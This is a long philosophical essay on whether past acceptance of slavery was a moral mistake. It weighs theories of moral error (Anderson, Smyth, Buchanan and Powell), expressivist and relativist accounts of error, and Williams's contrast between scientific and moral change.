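John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", is a difficult case for all of these explanations. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had earlier been a slave-ship captain who raped, tortured and killed some of the people he transported. He was deeply religious and had no scruples about any of it. He can't have been ignorant of what happened on his own ships, whether by choice or because of his surroundings. If he chose not to know that these things were wrong, that still doesn't explain how he managed not to know it.

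### Power and protest

Anderson introduces a lecture on British abolition with Newton's life. Newton came to look back on his conduct with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge the slave trade. The main change in the intervening years was that other people had started objecting, and he hadn't needed to learn any new facts about slave ships.

Anderson's explanation starts with the effects of power. Powerful people make the rules and can punish anyone below them who complains. They therefore hear few complaints and easily come to believe that everyone finds the rules acceptable. They can also ignore criticism with little consequence to themselves. In the podcast, she says that southern defenders of segregation were happy to let people talk forever because nothing came of it.

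Anderson argues that this bias can be corrected by contention, her term for the ways people complain about rules, demand changes and disrupt the rules' normal operation. Enslaved people walked off plantations without passes, broke tools, escaped and wrote accounts of what they had suffered. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. She compares contention with blinding in drug trials, where doctors and patients don't know who is getting the real drug, so their hopes can't influence the results. Both methods reduce a known source of error, though neither guarantees a true answer.

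The process continued after emancipation, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour. Anderson argues that freed people's disputes over its terms shaped what others understood freedom to mean.

Her theory applies widely, because subordinate groups in many societies have had little power to answer back. It covers women as well as slaves, since for centuries husbands and legislators could overrule women without having to listen to them. It also identifies a difference between past and present that historians can check. Where women can vote, organise and publish, men find it harder to remain unaware of their objections.

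Anderson can describe much of this difference without assuming that abolition was right. A slave who spoke against slavery risked a whipping, while a planter who spoke in its favour did not. A slaveholder could have accepted this description and still denied that a slave's objections were evidence about morality. Anderson counts them as evidence because, as a contractualist, she thinks correct moral principles are those that everyone could accept. But a slaveholder had no reason to agree that "everyone" included slaves, which is the circularity that Blunden and Lane object to.

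She does have an answer to slaveholders who boasted that their slaves were content. They had made the slaves' contentment part of their case for slavery, so escapes counted against it by their own standards. But she has no similar answer to Aristotle, who thought that slaves were naturally inferior and didn't rest his defence on whether they were happy.

### Why Britain, and why then?

Contention alone doesn't explain the timing of abolition either, since slaves had resisted in other civilisations without starting a lasting movement. Contention also doesn't always lead to moral progress, because social movements can be reactionary.

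In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes the timing of British abolition to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created a new political and moral environment in Britain. He argues that abolition appealed to Britons partly because it let them restore their "moral capital", or standing as a virtuous people. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* that economic interests lay behind abolition, and historians still disagree about whether he was right.

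If either of them is right, it was partly luck that people listened to the case against slavery when they did. This wouldn't necessarily make the change mere drift, since people who began listening to abolitionists because of the American war could still have learned something true. Others may have joined mainly because opposing slavery made them feel proud to be British, and their change of mind would be much weaker evidence that slavery was wrong.

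The campaigners' own accounts do little to distinguish these groups. Thomas Clarkson, a leading abolitionist, published a history of the movement in 1808 that credited its success to disinterested Christian compassion. According to Gresham College's *How to Place Slavery into British Identity*, such abolitionist histories were also meant to redeem Britain's political institutions and its empire. A historian who relied on Clarkson would find a vindicatory explanation largely because Clarkson had written one into his history.

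### Safety and inclusion

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell explain past moral mistakes by people's living conditions. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they argue that humans have an evolved capacity for both narrow and inclusive moralities, and that signs of threat from outsiders during a person's development tend to produce the narrow kind. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they say the relevant conditions include physical danger, infectious parasites, fierce competition between groups, and a lack of institutions through which groups can cooperate peacefully. They describe inclusive morality as a "luxury good" that spreads widely only where people have largely escaped these conditions, and add that the gains can erode if the conditions return.

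Researchers can measure disease and violence without taking any view of slavery, so this theory avoids circularity better than Anderson's. But it fits the history of slavery less well, because the planters and merchants who profited most from the Atlantic trade were among the richest people of their time, and wealth didn't make them inclusive. The subordination of women is an even worse fit. Men have mostly lived in the same households as the women they subordinated, so fear of dangerous outsiders doesn't seem to explain it.

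Even where the theory fits, it may not show that anyone corrected a mistake. People also buy more silk when they get richer, but not because they have learned something about silk. To turn their account into a theory of error, Buchanan and Powell would need to show that fear makes people worse at judging who deserves moral concern, not just less willing to make the sacrifices it requires. That may well be true. Frightened people often exaggerate how dangerous strangers are, for instance, but the broader claim needs separate evidence.

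### Smyth's own answer

In his later paper, Smyth tries to explain why many people came to hold what he calls emancipatory values, which call for freeing people from domination. They replaced "natural order" values, on which people at the bottom of society are there because they are naturally inferior. He identifies three conditions that made the change possible:

- **Inwardness.** From about the sixteenth century, Europeans paid more attention to their own thoughts and feelings. Novels encouraged this, and one military gentleman wrote to Rousseau about the "delicious tears" he had shed over *Julie*.
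- **Resources.** People gained money, literacy and information, which made freedom more useful to them and rebellion less hopeless. Of about 300,000 peasants who joined the German revolt of 1524–25, the authorities killed 100,000. Most participants in the German and Austrian revolutions of 1848 suffered nothing worse than exile.
- **Connection.** Cities and railways made it easier for people to act together. A working-class woman in northern England could take a train to London and join the campaign for the vote.

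Severe oppression then triggered the change. Slaves in Haiti, persecuted Protestants and the conscripts of two world wars had good reason to want a defence against their rulers, and the ideal of emancipation provided one. Smyth doesn't think the novels worked by making readers more sympathetic to others. He suggests that a French officer could weep over a fictional woman without treating real women any better.

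Smyth wants this history to count in favour of emancipatory values without assuming that they are correct. He compares it with the history of medicine, where someone who doesn't accept modern medical theory can still see that people live longer than they used to. Similarly, he thinks someone who doesn't hold emancipatory values could notice that natural order values flourish mainly where most people are poor, isolated and unable to express themselves. Knowledge doesn't generally grow in such conditions. Mathematicians, for example, don't make more discoveries when they are hungry and cut off from one another. Smyth argues that it would be strange if moral knowledge were an exception.

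This account comes closest to passing both of his tests. The difference between then and now is large and fairly easy to document, and someone could recognise it without being an abolitionist. But the same conditions would also have helped people at the bottom pursue their interests. Once they could read, travel and organise, they would have demanded better treatment whether or not there was any moral truth to discover. Mathematics doesn't have a similar problem, because few people gain or lose much from the answer to a sum.

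The role of self-interest would probably not trouble Smyth, since he now denies that it generally distorts moral judgement. But to show that the change was a correction, he has to explain what people learned from one another once everyone could speak, and not just point out that emancipatory values win under those conditions. Anderson's account of the escaping slaves provides part of that explanation, because it identifies something specific that the slaveholders were wrong about and the evidence that showed it. Combining the two accounts looks more promising than using either alone, at least for slavery in Britain and America.

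### What mistakes might people be making now?

A theory of moral error that exempts people living today is suspiciously convenient. If power and comfort helped keep slaveholders from seeing what they were doing, there is no obvious reason why that effect would have ended when Britain passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. The theory should therefore give some idea of where to look for mistakes today.

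Anderson's account points to practices whose beneficiaries control the people affected and seldom have to hear their objections. Prisons and the treatment of undocumented workers are possible examples. Her account also suggests that it is a warning sign when the beneficiaries talk confidently about how content the people affected are. If the cockroach example is a good guide, showing that such talk is false may just lead the beneficiaries to find another defence.

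Consistency reasoning instead draws attention to Singer's example of a distant starving child. Buchanan and Powell's theory suggests that people will become less inclusive in a severe economic crisis or a pandemic, even without new arguments for exclusion.

Farm animals are a difficult case for Anderson. She relied on what slaves did and said to show that they rejected slavery, but animals can't sign petitions or explain what they object to. Campaigners have to speak for them and can't ask them whether they have got it right. If societies discover their moral mistakes mainly through contention, mistakes about animals may last longer than mistakes about living people, and so may mistakes about people not yet born, who can't protest either.

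However, an inability to object doesn't prove that anyone is being wronged. Parents are right to overrule a screaming toddler who wants to play with a kitchen knife. Their case depends on facts about knives that almost anyone can check, and the child will probably agree with them later. The slaveholders' case depended on the claim that their slaves were content, which their own advertisements for the return of runaways contradicted.

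## Can a moral judgement be mistaken if there are no independent moral facts?

Any explanation of why people wrongly accepted slavery assumes that they were mistaken. Moral realists can say what the mistake was, since they think slavery was wrong whatever anyone thought of it. Antirealists deny that there are independent moral facts, but most don't want to conclude that the slaveholders were right. They need another account of what a moral mistake is, and their accounts differ on whether a whole society can be mistaken.

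### Getting one's own values wrong

On the simplest form of subjectivism, someone who really approves of slavery can't be mistaken in calling it just. The philosopher Sharon Street defends a subtler form, on which a value judgement is true for a person if it follows from their deepest values and the non-moral facts. People can easily be wrong about what follows. Suppose a Bristol merchant in 1750 thinks a share in a slave voyage is a respectable investment, but one of his deepest values is that nobody should suffer for another person's profit. His judgement is then false by his own standards, even if he never notices.

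This account gives no grounds for saying that a thoroughly and consistently cruel person is mistaken. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and whose beliefs and desires are perfectly coherent. If the truth of his judgements depends on his own values, he seems to be right that he should torture people.

According to Smyth's *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, Street nevertheless expects her theory to fit ordinary views about what people have reason to do. She would then have to say that huge numbers of people in the past were mistaken about their own reasons, and Smyth thinks she needs to explain how that happened. The claim is also hard to check, because nobody can ask a planter who died in 1790 what he valued most, and a historian who already opposes slavery may be tempted to attribute to him deep values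 that would have given him reason to reject it.

For a cultural relativist, a moral judgement is mistaken if it misreads the standards of the speaker's own society. If those standards are just what most people think, the majority can't be wrong, and early critics of slavery were mistaken until enough people agreed with them. But Smyth points out that every viable relativist theory leaves some gap between the attitudes people have and the ones that make moral judgements true. A relativist could say, for example, that a society's standards are the principles its members appeal to when they justify their institutions. On this view, Americans who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal but went on accepting slavery may have misread their own standards.

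### What an expressivist can call a mistake

Expressivists seem to have more trouble, because they think a moral judgement is an attitude such as disapproval. Bex-Priestley (2018) illustrates the problem in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*. Someone who believes the cat is on the mat when it isn't has made a mistake, but someone who merely wants it to be there has an unsatisfied desire and needn't have got anything wrong.

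The British philosopher Simon Blackburn tries to show that expressivists can still talk about morality much as realists do, a project he calls quasi-realism. He starts from a modest theory of truth, on which calling a claim true adds nothing to it. On this theory, "It is true that slavery is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "slavery is wrong", so an expressivist who disapproves of slavery can say that its defenders held a false view. She can even say that slavery would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. This expresses her disapproval of slavery in all circumstances, including imaginary ones in which she approves of it herself.

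Doubts about one's own present views are harder to make sense of. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor imagines a student called Ava who has written a paper arguing that eating meat is wrong. She is confident of her thesis but admits that she might be mistaken, because ethics is hard and many smart people disagree with her. If her view is an attitude, it isn't obvious what she is worried about.

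Blackburn answers that Ava is worried about how she came to have her attitude. She admires qualities such as being well informed, sensitive, imaginative and coherent, and she knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. She may lack them too. On this account, when she says she might be mistaken, she means she might change her mind if she improved in the ways she admires.

A person's idea of an improvement might itself improve. Bex-Priestley describes a chain of imaginary observers, in which the person admires Irene, Irene admires Jon, and so on up to Edna, who sees no way to improve. The person's judgement is mistaken if Edna would reject it. If the chain never ends, the true judgements are those that no further improvement would overturn.

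### A kind of mistake that only other people can make

Blackburn's account works well for everyday doubts, as Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), acknowledges. He argues that it breaks down for fundamental mistakes, meaning ones that the person could never correct by any route they would endorse. His argument, applied to Ava, runs as follows:

1. A moral belief is stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead them to give it up.
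2. Other people can have stable moral beliefs that are mistaken. Caligula's belief that he should torture people may be one.
3. On Blackburn's account, Ava's belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to give it up.
4. If her belief is stable, there is no such improvement, so it can't be mistaken.
5. Ava therefore has a guarantee, which she can discover without looking at any evidence, against a kind of mistake that she thinks other people can make.

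Blackburn himself wrote that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt oneself from the defects that lead others into error. Egan concludes that quasi-realists have to make that exemption.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that the argument conflates two claims. The first is that Ava's belief is true if nothing she could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. The second is that it is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. He accepts only the second, which gives Ava no special status because it applies equally to Caligula. Either of them might fail to recognise a real improvement.

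Ridge (2015) agrees in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that the original argument conflates these claims, but thinks the reply is incomplete. Quasi-realists have promised to explain what state of mind people are in when they make realist-sounding remarks. As the philosopher Sebastian Köhler objected, Blackburn doesn't say what state of mind Ava is in when she thinks that her belief might be both stable and wrong. Beddor adds that the reply is circular. Blackburn says that if a belief is false, replacing it with the truth would be an improvement. It follows trivially that a belief which survives every improvement is true, but this doesn't explain what a moral mistake is.

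Ridge's own solution distinguishes what would happen from what could. He is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he hasn't completely ruled out that a fairy would keep it in the air. Similarly, Ava can believe that her view would survive every improvement and still allow a small chance that it wouldn't. The two thoughts conflict only if she is absolutely certain that her view is stable, and in that case the problem is her overconfidence rather than expressivism. Ridge doesn't claim such certainty even for his belief that pleasure is sometimes good in itself, because able philosophers have argued that nothing is really good.

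This seems to deal with the doubts people actually have. However, Bex-Priestley shows that a problem remains even for someone who isn't certain that any of her beliefs is stable. Some of them may be stable without her knowing it, and an expressivist has to accept that any stable ones are true. A realist doesn't have to accept this, because she can suppose that she is one of the unlucky people whose mistakes no amount of reflection would correct.

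An expressivist could remove the asymmetry by holding either that everyone, including Caligula, would eventually agree if they kept improving, or that Caligula's judgements are true in their own way. Bex-Priestley can't accept the second view and doesn't rely on the first. He accepts the asymmetry but argues that it is harmless, because Ava can still doubt every one of her moral views, even though she can't think that her false ones are beyond correction.

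Beddor tries to avoid the asymmetry with a different account of doubt. He thinks that when Ava says she might be mistaken, she expresses some confidence in the opposite view. If she is 80% sure that eating meat is wrong, she can leave some chance that it isn't, even if she supposes that her view would survive every improvement.

Expressivists then have to explain what it is to be 80% sure of an attitude. Michael Smith pointed out that how sure someone is that an act is wrong differs from how wrong they think it is, whereas disapproval seems to vary only in strength. To solve this, Beddor draws on work by Andrew Sepielli and separates how severe the blame is from how strongly a person approves of it. In a simplified version, someone who is nearly sure that eating meat is slightly wrong strongly approves of blaming meat-eaters mildly. Someone who suspects that it is very wrong moderately approves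 of blaming them severely.

If this works, Ava's remark makes sense, but we still don't know what she would have got wrong. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester tries to explain what makes moral judgements incorrect without treating them as descriptions of the world.

So most of the original worry is gone. Nobody knows which of their moral beliefs are stable, and an expressivist has as much reason as anyone to listen to her critics. But at least on Blackburn's account, she still can't suppose that her own errors are incurable. Bex-Priestley counts this as an advantage over realism. A realist has to explain why Caligula's moral faculties are faulty and her own are not, while an expressivist can say that she has no choice but to think she can find the truth.

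I doubt this is much of an advantage, because a slaveholder who accepted expressivism could say the same about himself. This is another case of explanatory symmetry. Bex-Priestley would reply that decent people have features that make them better moral inquirers than Caligula, but he grants that it is a moral question which features those are. So an expressivist still needs the kind of theory of error that Smyth asks for to show that the abolitionists were better placed than the slaveholders.

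### How far away can someone be and still be wrong?

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice that people show in conversation. People have to live together, so they need to talk about their disagreements, and it would be smug to demand more openness from others than they offer. An expressivist can avoid this as well as anyone. Lenman also suspects that few disagreements between people who can talk to each other are fundamental in Egan's sense, because even bitter opponents agree about a great deal.

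Lenman then imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose morality is deeply alien and perhaps horrible. No argument could move either side, and there is no prospect of forming a community with them. Lenman sees no point in calling the Others wrong. He thinks they are just very different, and compares their behaviour to an earthquake, which can be terrible without being a moral failing. He follows Bernard Williams, who called this kind of view the "relativism of distance".

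This modesty helps quasi-realists answer an objection from Street. She argues that evolution has heavily influenced people's values and had no tendency to lead them to independent moral truths. Quasi-realists who claim that there are such truths must therefore explain, as realists must, how anyone could have found them. Lenman and Gibbard answer that quasi-realists need only a modest objectivity, enough for people to reason together about how to live.

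What this modesty implies about the past is less clear. Lenman confidently rejects many beliefs that people in history held with equal confidence, and he doesn't treat those people as aliens. But if the point of moral talk is to work out how to live together, telling a dead Babylonian that he was wrong may seem to achieve little. One possible answer is that people criticise the dead partly to settle what they should do themselves. Someone who explains what was wrong with a Babylonian law is also explaining why her own society shouldn't adopt it.

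### Two ways of denying that past people were wrong

Smyth discusses two views that go further and imply that most past societies made no moral mistake, in which case nobody needs a theory of error.

The first is open to philosophers such as Frank Jackson, who think that basic moral truths hold because of the meanings of moral words. On this view, certain obvious judgements fix what a moral concept is, so a society that makes very different judgements may have a different concept. An American and an Englishman who argue about whether footballers may carry the ball are probably thinking of different games. A modern reader and an ancient defender of slavery might similarly be using different moral concepts.

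The problem is that people who don't share concepts can't agree either. Many modern philosophers think Aristotle was right about courage or friendship, but if they don't share his concepts, they are talking about something else. Jackson seems unwilling to go this far. According to Smyth, he suggests that apparently mistaken moral systems are immature versions of ours. But anyone who says this must also explain the immaturity, and in particular how whole societies failed to grasp the obvious judgements that gave their own concepts meaning.

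The other way is to say that past judgements were true for the people who made them. Relativists can say this if a judgement's truth depends on the society it comes from. The American judge Richard Posner inferred from his relativism that "moral progress" has no useful meaning. Smyth thinks this doesn't follow, because relativism doesn't guarantee that every society is right by its own standards. But a relativist may have to say that the ancient Babylonians acted on a true moral belief when they drowned women for adultery, which is the kind of conclusion relativists usually try to avoid.

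Some moral realists can reach a similar conclusion. Naturalists such as Richard Boyd, Peter Railton and David Copp, who tie moral truth to the norms that do most for people's welfare, can allow that different norms are best in different conditions. In a very harsh environment, a system that includes slavery might be the best available, and the belief that slavery was required would be true there, though it is false in our conditions. If slavery stopped being best when conditions improved, giving it up would have been an adaptation to the new conditions rather than a correction or value drift.

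But this defence covers only some of the past. For example, Smyth can't see how letting husbands abuse their wives could have added to overall welfare. He also expects most consequentialists, who judge norms by their results, to be reluctant to accept that people have often had a duty to enslave others, and to argue that the conditions for such a duty rarely or never existed. If they are right, the many people who believed that slavery was necessary were mistaken, and someone has to explain why.

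### When a whole society is wrong by its own lights

A society can be wrong by someone else's standards without being wrong by its own. It is wrong by its own standards if its members' values, together with the facts, count against what they believe. Street's subjectivism allows this whenever the members' deepest values count against their practices. Cultural relativism allows it only if a society's standards are more fundamental than majority opinion. If Jackson is right that some moral systems are immature, their members' own concepts should count against their mistaken judgements. But that can't happen if the members had different concepts and their judgements expressed those concepts correctly.

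On Blackburn's view, whether a society's moral beliefs are mistaken depends on whether they would survive changes that its own members would welcome. If they would, an expressivist today can still call the beliefs wrong, but only by her own standards, not theirs. Realism leaves the most room for error, because it allows a society to be wrong even if nothing in its outlook counts against its practices. Its members might then be unable to discover their mistake by thinking harder about what they already value.

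The difference matters to anyone who has only a society's own judgements to learn from. American slaveholders professed republican principles and said that their slaves were contented. Someone who took both seriously, and knew that slaves ran away, could have built a case against slavery without adding any values of their own. Aristotle's defence of slavery offers less material for such a case. His factual claims about slaves' powers of reasoning could be corrected. But if he would still have defended slavery after learning that those claims were false, and nothing else he valued conflicted with it, then a perfect understanding of his values would only have produced a more consistent defence of slavery.

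## How far is moral error like error in science?

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that every combustible material contains a substance called phlogiston and gives it off when it burns. The theory was wrong, but it explained a lot. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so chemists took it to be nearly pure phlogiston. They thought a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air in the jar can absorb only so much phlogiston. In their account, a metal heated in air turns to a dull powder, called a calx, because it loses phlogiston, and the calx turns back into metal when heated with charcoal because the charcoal gives it some.

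The theory had trouble explaining why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, since the metal was supposed to have lost something. In the 1770s the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed vessel and found that the total weight didn't change. When he opened the vessel, air rushed in, and the weight of that air matched what the tin had gained. He concluded that the metal had taken up a part of the air, which he later named oxygen.

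Lavoisier's theory also explains why phlogiston had seemed right. Burning does involve a transfer between the material and the air, but the chemists had the direction wrong. The candle goes out because oxygen runs low, and charcoal restores the metal by taking oxygen away. Burning wood seems to lose something because most of its products escape as gas. Someone who studied only wood and candles could easily have believed in phlogiston. The evidence against it came from weighing metals in sealed vessels. Believers in phlogiston also had balances, and some had been trying for years to explain the extra weight, so they could see that Lavoisier had solved a problem of theirs.

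If giving up slavery was like giving up phlogiston, slavery's critics should be able to explain what made its defenders' view convincing and give those defenders a reason they could recognise for dropping it.

### Winning without winning an argument

Bernard Williams thought that science often changes in this way and that moral outlooks mostly don't. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, he says that a vindicatory explanation must give some reason to prefer the newer view, and that people who held the earlier view must also have had reason to recognise the change as an improvement. He also says that a later scientific theory typically includes the earlier one as a special case. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, illustrates this with Einstein's physics, which gives almost the same results as Newton's in familiar conditions. A follower of Newton could therefore see why the old theory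 had worked so well and what the new one added. But phlogiston theory isn't a special case of any later theory, so a vindicatory history doesn't need this feature.

Williams contrasts such cases with the way liberal ideas of equality replaced the hierarchies of the *ancien régime*, the old European order of inherited rank. He says the liberals may not have prevailed by winning an argument. That would have required both sides to share some aim, such as freedom or reason, that liberal ideas served better. He doubts that they shared one until late in the process, because ideas of freedom and reason were themselves changing. In a scientific crisis, all sides accept that something needs explaining, such as the weight of a calx, but the old order's crises were of confidence and legitimacy. An aristocrat whose tenants stopped deferring to him had lost his authority, but he hadn't necessarily encountered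 a fact that his outlook couldn't explain.

A liberal can still say that the aristocrat was wrong. Williams thinks this may convey only that the aristocrat's outlook fails when judged by arguments meant to make such outlooks fail. He wonders "whether a tune as thin as this is worth whistling at all". But he doesn't want liberals to give up their values. He sees no reason for disappointment, because nobody chooses an outlook from outside history, and the history that produced liberal values also produced the people who hold them.

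Williams's contrast fits some defenders of slavery better than others. The slaveholder Brisbane, who couldn't answer the case against slavery without abandoning his republican principles, did lose an argument in Williams's sense. Aristotle is harder to place. But *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* (Heysse 2010) points out that Williams made an exception for justice when he discussed judgements of the past, because past societies had their own ideas of justice. In *Shame and Necessity*, his book on Greek ethics, Williams argued that most Greeks regarded slavery as necessary and didn't seriously ask whether it was just. If he was right, their view rested partly on a belief about what a society needs to function. Later societies could show that belief to be false by managing without slaves, and a Greek would have had some reason to take notice.

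### Why agreement would not be enough

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams contrasts science and ethics by what would explain agreement in each, whether or not people ever reach it. If scientists come to agree, the best explanation may be that the world is as they say. But even if everyone came to share the same general moral beliefs, Williams thinks it would be a mistake to say that the facts explained their agreement. This challenges philosophers such as Michael Huemer, who treat the spread of liberal values as evidence for those values.

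To explain what it means for the facts to guide people, Williams describes an "absolute conception" of the world, a picture that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of whoever holds it. Investigators with different senses and a different culture could therefore arrive at it too. It would presumably include the mass of an oxygen atom but not the greenness of grass, because creatures with other eyes might never see that color.

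People can still know that grass is green. The science of vision explains how eyes respond to light from surfaces, and this explanation justifies relying on colour judgements by showing that they help people get around the physical world. It also supplies a theory of error by explaining when those judgements go wrong, for instance when orange street lamps make a red car look brown.

Williams argues that nothing similar works for morality. A social scientist might explain how a moral code helps people find their way around their society, but any workable code does this for some society, including a code that permits slavery in a slave society. People want to know whether living by a particular code is a good way to live compared with others, which is itself an ethical question. Williams thinks an ethical theory could answer that question but couldn't also explain why people held the beliefs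 it implies were wrong.

Srinivasan thinks he dismisses this possibility far too quickly. An ethical theory may not explain errors by itself, but it could do so together with psychology and history, as Elizabeth Anderson's account of power tries to do. The contrast with colour still matters, because scientists can show that street lamps distort colour vision without settling the colour of any car, whereas Anderson struggled to show that power distorts moral judgement without assuming that slaves' objections count.

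Williams accepts that people make ordinary moral mistakes. Words such as "coward" and "brutality", which philosophers call thick concepts, describe and evaluate at the same time, and people who share them can apply them wrongly. Someone who calls a soldier a coward for leaving the front can discover the mistake by learning that he was carrying an urgent message. Williams thinks people who apply these concepts correctly can have moral knowledge, at least while they don't question the concepts. Srinivasan objects that, on this view, people in a patriarchal society could know that a woman deserved an insulting name for having several lovers. She thinks such judgements are false because the condemnation built into the word is unjustified.

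Williams also allows that some basic moral ideas have a reassuring history. According to Queloz's *A Shelter from Luck*, Williams traces the idea of obligation to everyone's need to rely on not being killed or assaulted, and argues that any society would need some such idea. This history is vindicatory in a broader sense, since understanding the idea's origin needn't weaken anyone's confidence in it. But it does little to settle the dispute about slavery, because slaveholders had obligations too, and the dispute was over whom they owed them to.

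### What disagreement has to involve

Crispin Wright proposed another way to tell factual subjects from the rest, which he called cognitive command. Suppose two cameras photograph the same scene and produce different pictures. Either they were pointing at slightly different things, conditions were bad for one of them, or one wasn't working properly. Wright thought that when people disagree about a fully factual subject, at least one of them must similarly have wrong or missing information, have judged in poor conditions, or have reasoned badly, for example through prejudice. He made exceptions for vague questions and for people who demand different amounts of evidence before they commit themselves.

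Disputes about jokes seem to fail the test, since two people can hear the same joke, understand it perfectly and disagree about whether it is funny without either having made a mistake. Disputes about phlogiston seem to pass it, since a chemist who went on believing in it had presumably missed something or judged the evidence badly.

Many disagreements about slavery involved shortcomings of Wright's kind, such as a sugar buyer's refusal to read about plantations. But Wright required the nature of the subject to guarantee a shortcoming in every case. The difficult case is a consistent Caligula, who knows exactly how much his victims suffer and enjoys it. A realist could say that his failure to see that cruelty is wrong is itself the shortcoming, but the same reply is available for any subject, including jokes, where we can accuse the other person of a defective sense of humour. To pass the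 test in a meaningful way, morality would need a shortcoming that we can describe without repeating the disputed judgement.

Cognitive command is therefore more demanding than Smyth's theory of error because it applies to every possible disagreement, including those with imaginary villains. But it is also less demanding, since it requires only that somebody has made a mistake, whether the slaveholder or the abolitionist.

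### The vapour trail and the burning cat

Harman based his challenge to moral facts on a contrast between two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight, and immediately judges that this is wrong. Both observers rely on what they already believe. Someone who knew no physics would see only a streak of mist, and someone raised to think animals don't matter might take the burning for a prank.

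Harman thought the two observations have different kinds of explanation. The proton helps to explain why the physicist saw a trail, and so why she believed a proton had passed. To explain the other observer's judgement, he argued, we need only mention the burning cat and the observer's moral upbringing. The act's actual wrongness seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain things all the time. People naturally say that Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon tested this explanation by asking what would have happened if Hitler hadn't been depraved. Hitler would then have been a very different person and wouldn't have ordered the murder of millions. The explanation in the cat example passes the same test. If the children's act hadn't been wrong, it would have differed in some other way too. The cat might have been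 a toy, for example, and then the observer wouldn't have condemned the act.

Harman's defenders can accept all this and still say that the moral fact adds nothing to the explanation. Hitler's hatred, ambition and indifference to suffering might fully explain what he did, and "depraved" might merely be our verdict on them. Sturgeon's defenders can answer that the same reasoning would rule out too many other explanations. The movements of particles might fully explain why a window broke, but a thrown stone still broke it. This seems a fair reply to the claim that moral explanations must be empty.

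Sturgeon's test is less help in deciding which moral explanations are correct. A slaveholder could have said that his slaves ran away because they were ungrateful, and that grateful slaves would have stayed. His explanation passes the test if we start from his moral beliefs, just as the explanation of Hitler passes if we start from ours. Physicists also start from their existing theories, as Sturgeon emphasised, but they can usually find a further observation that would favour one theory over another. The slaveholder's explanation can be tested in this way only if he says more about how grateful people would behave. For instance, if he claimed that his slaves had been contented until abolitionists misled them, evidence of earlier escapes would count against him.

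### Is the comparison fair to ethics?

Williams may have made science look better than ethics by comparing it with the wrong rivals. Srinivasan argues that he compares modern science with close relatives, such as Newton's physics, but liberal morality with a distant opponent, the *ancien régime*. If it is enough for supporters of *some* rival view to have reason to welcome the change, ethics meets the standard too, since liberals who supported empire had reasons of their own to become liberals who opposed it. If supporters of *every* rival view must have such reason, science doesn't meet the standard, because many people in history have held religious or magical outlooks that gave them no reason to regard modern science as an improvement.

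She takes her examples of distant rivals to science from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. If the two groups argued, they would eventually run out of reasons that both accept. Wittgenstein wrote that persuasion then takes over, as when missionaries convert people.

Srinivasan is right that Williams uses two standards, and Williams's contrast between science and ethics is less sharp than he suggests. But people whose methods are far from science may still have more in common with scientists than people with very different moral views have with each other. People who consult an oracle about a harvest or an illness presumably want the crops to grow and the patient to live. If another method did much better, they would have their own reason to be interested, even if they could explain away the oracle's failures. Aristotle and an abolitionist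 might both have wanted a good society, but they disagreed about whose lives had to go well for it to be good.

Srinivasan also considers the reply that nobody needs to satisfy distant rivals. On an externalist view of knowledge, a person knows something if their way of forming beliefs is reliable, whether or not they can prove it to others. Wittgenstein, writing before the space age, imagined people who believed that humans sometimes travelled to the moon. He insisted that these people were wrong "and we know it". On the externalist view, someone lucky enough to grow up with a reliable moral outlook could likewise know that slavery is wrong.

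The obvious worry is that this tests an outlook against itself. Srinivasan thinks an outlook does better if it can also explain why other people don't share it. But she acknowledges that religious believers can often do this, for example by saying that the Holy Spirit has enabled them to see what others miss. She also describes the externalist reply, without endorsing it, that the abolitionists may have had knowledge even if their opponents would never have granted that they did. This reply doesn't help a person find out whether she is one of those lucky enough to have knowledge. Steadfast views of disagreement have the same problem.

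### Attempts to supply a moral vindication

David Wiggins thought that some moral beliefs have vindicatory explanations, which explain why people came to hold a belief by showing that there is nothing else to think once they understand the question. The belief that 7 + 5 = 12 can be explained this way, and Wiggins thought the belief that slavery is unjust could be too.

For most of history, though, people did think something else about slavery, so Wiggins has to say that they didn't fully understand the question. Such a failure is easy to show in arithmetic, where a child who says that 7 and 5 make 13 can recount with counters, a method she already trusts. But a slaveholder might have agreed with an opponent of slavery about every blow and every sale and still have drawn a different conclusion. Wiggins seems to accept that his explanations won't convince everyone. According to Longworth's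 *Vindicating Reasons* (2021), he holds that anyone who can understand a vindicatory explanation of a belief must share the belief. On that view, a committed slaveholder could not have understood the explanation of why he was wrong.

Longworth thinks this may be acceptable, because some good reasons for a belief might be available only to people who already hold it. He borrows the historian Eric Hobsbawm's case of a community in the Peruvian Andes that has disputed the ownership of some high pastures since the late sixteenth century. In each generation, illiterate older men took boys up to the land and showed them the old boundaries. Suppose the community was entitled to the land and passed this knowledge on correctly. Its members would then know the land was theirs, even if a historian with no independent records couldn't confirm it. Longworth concludes that the lack of a vindicatory history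 doesn't by itself discredit a belief.

That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to the owners of the neighbouring estates. If they had handed down a different boundary with equal confidence, an outsider would need records to decide which boundary was correct, and so would a member of either group who had begun to wonder. People who ask whether the rejection of slavery was a correction are often in this position.

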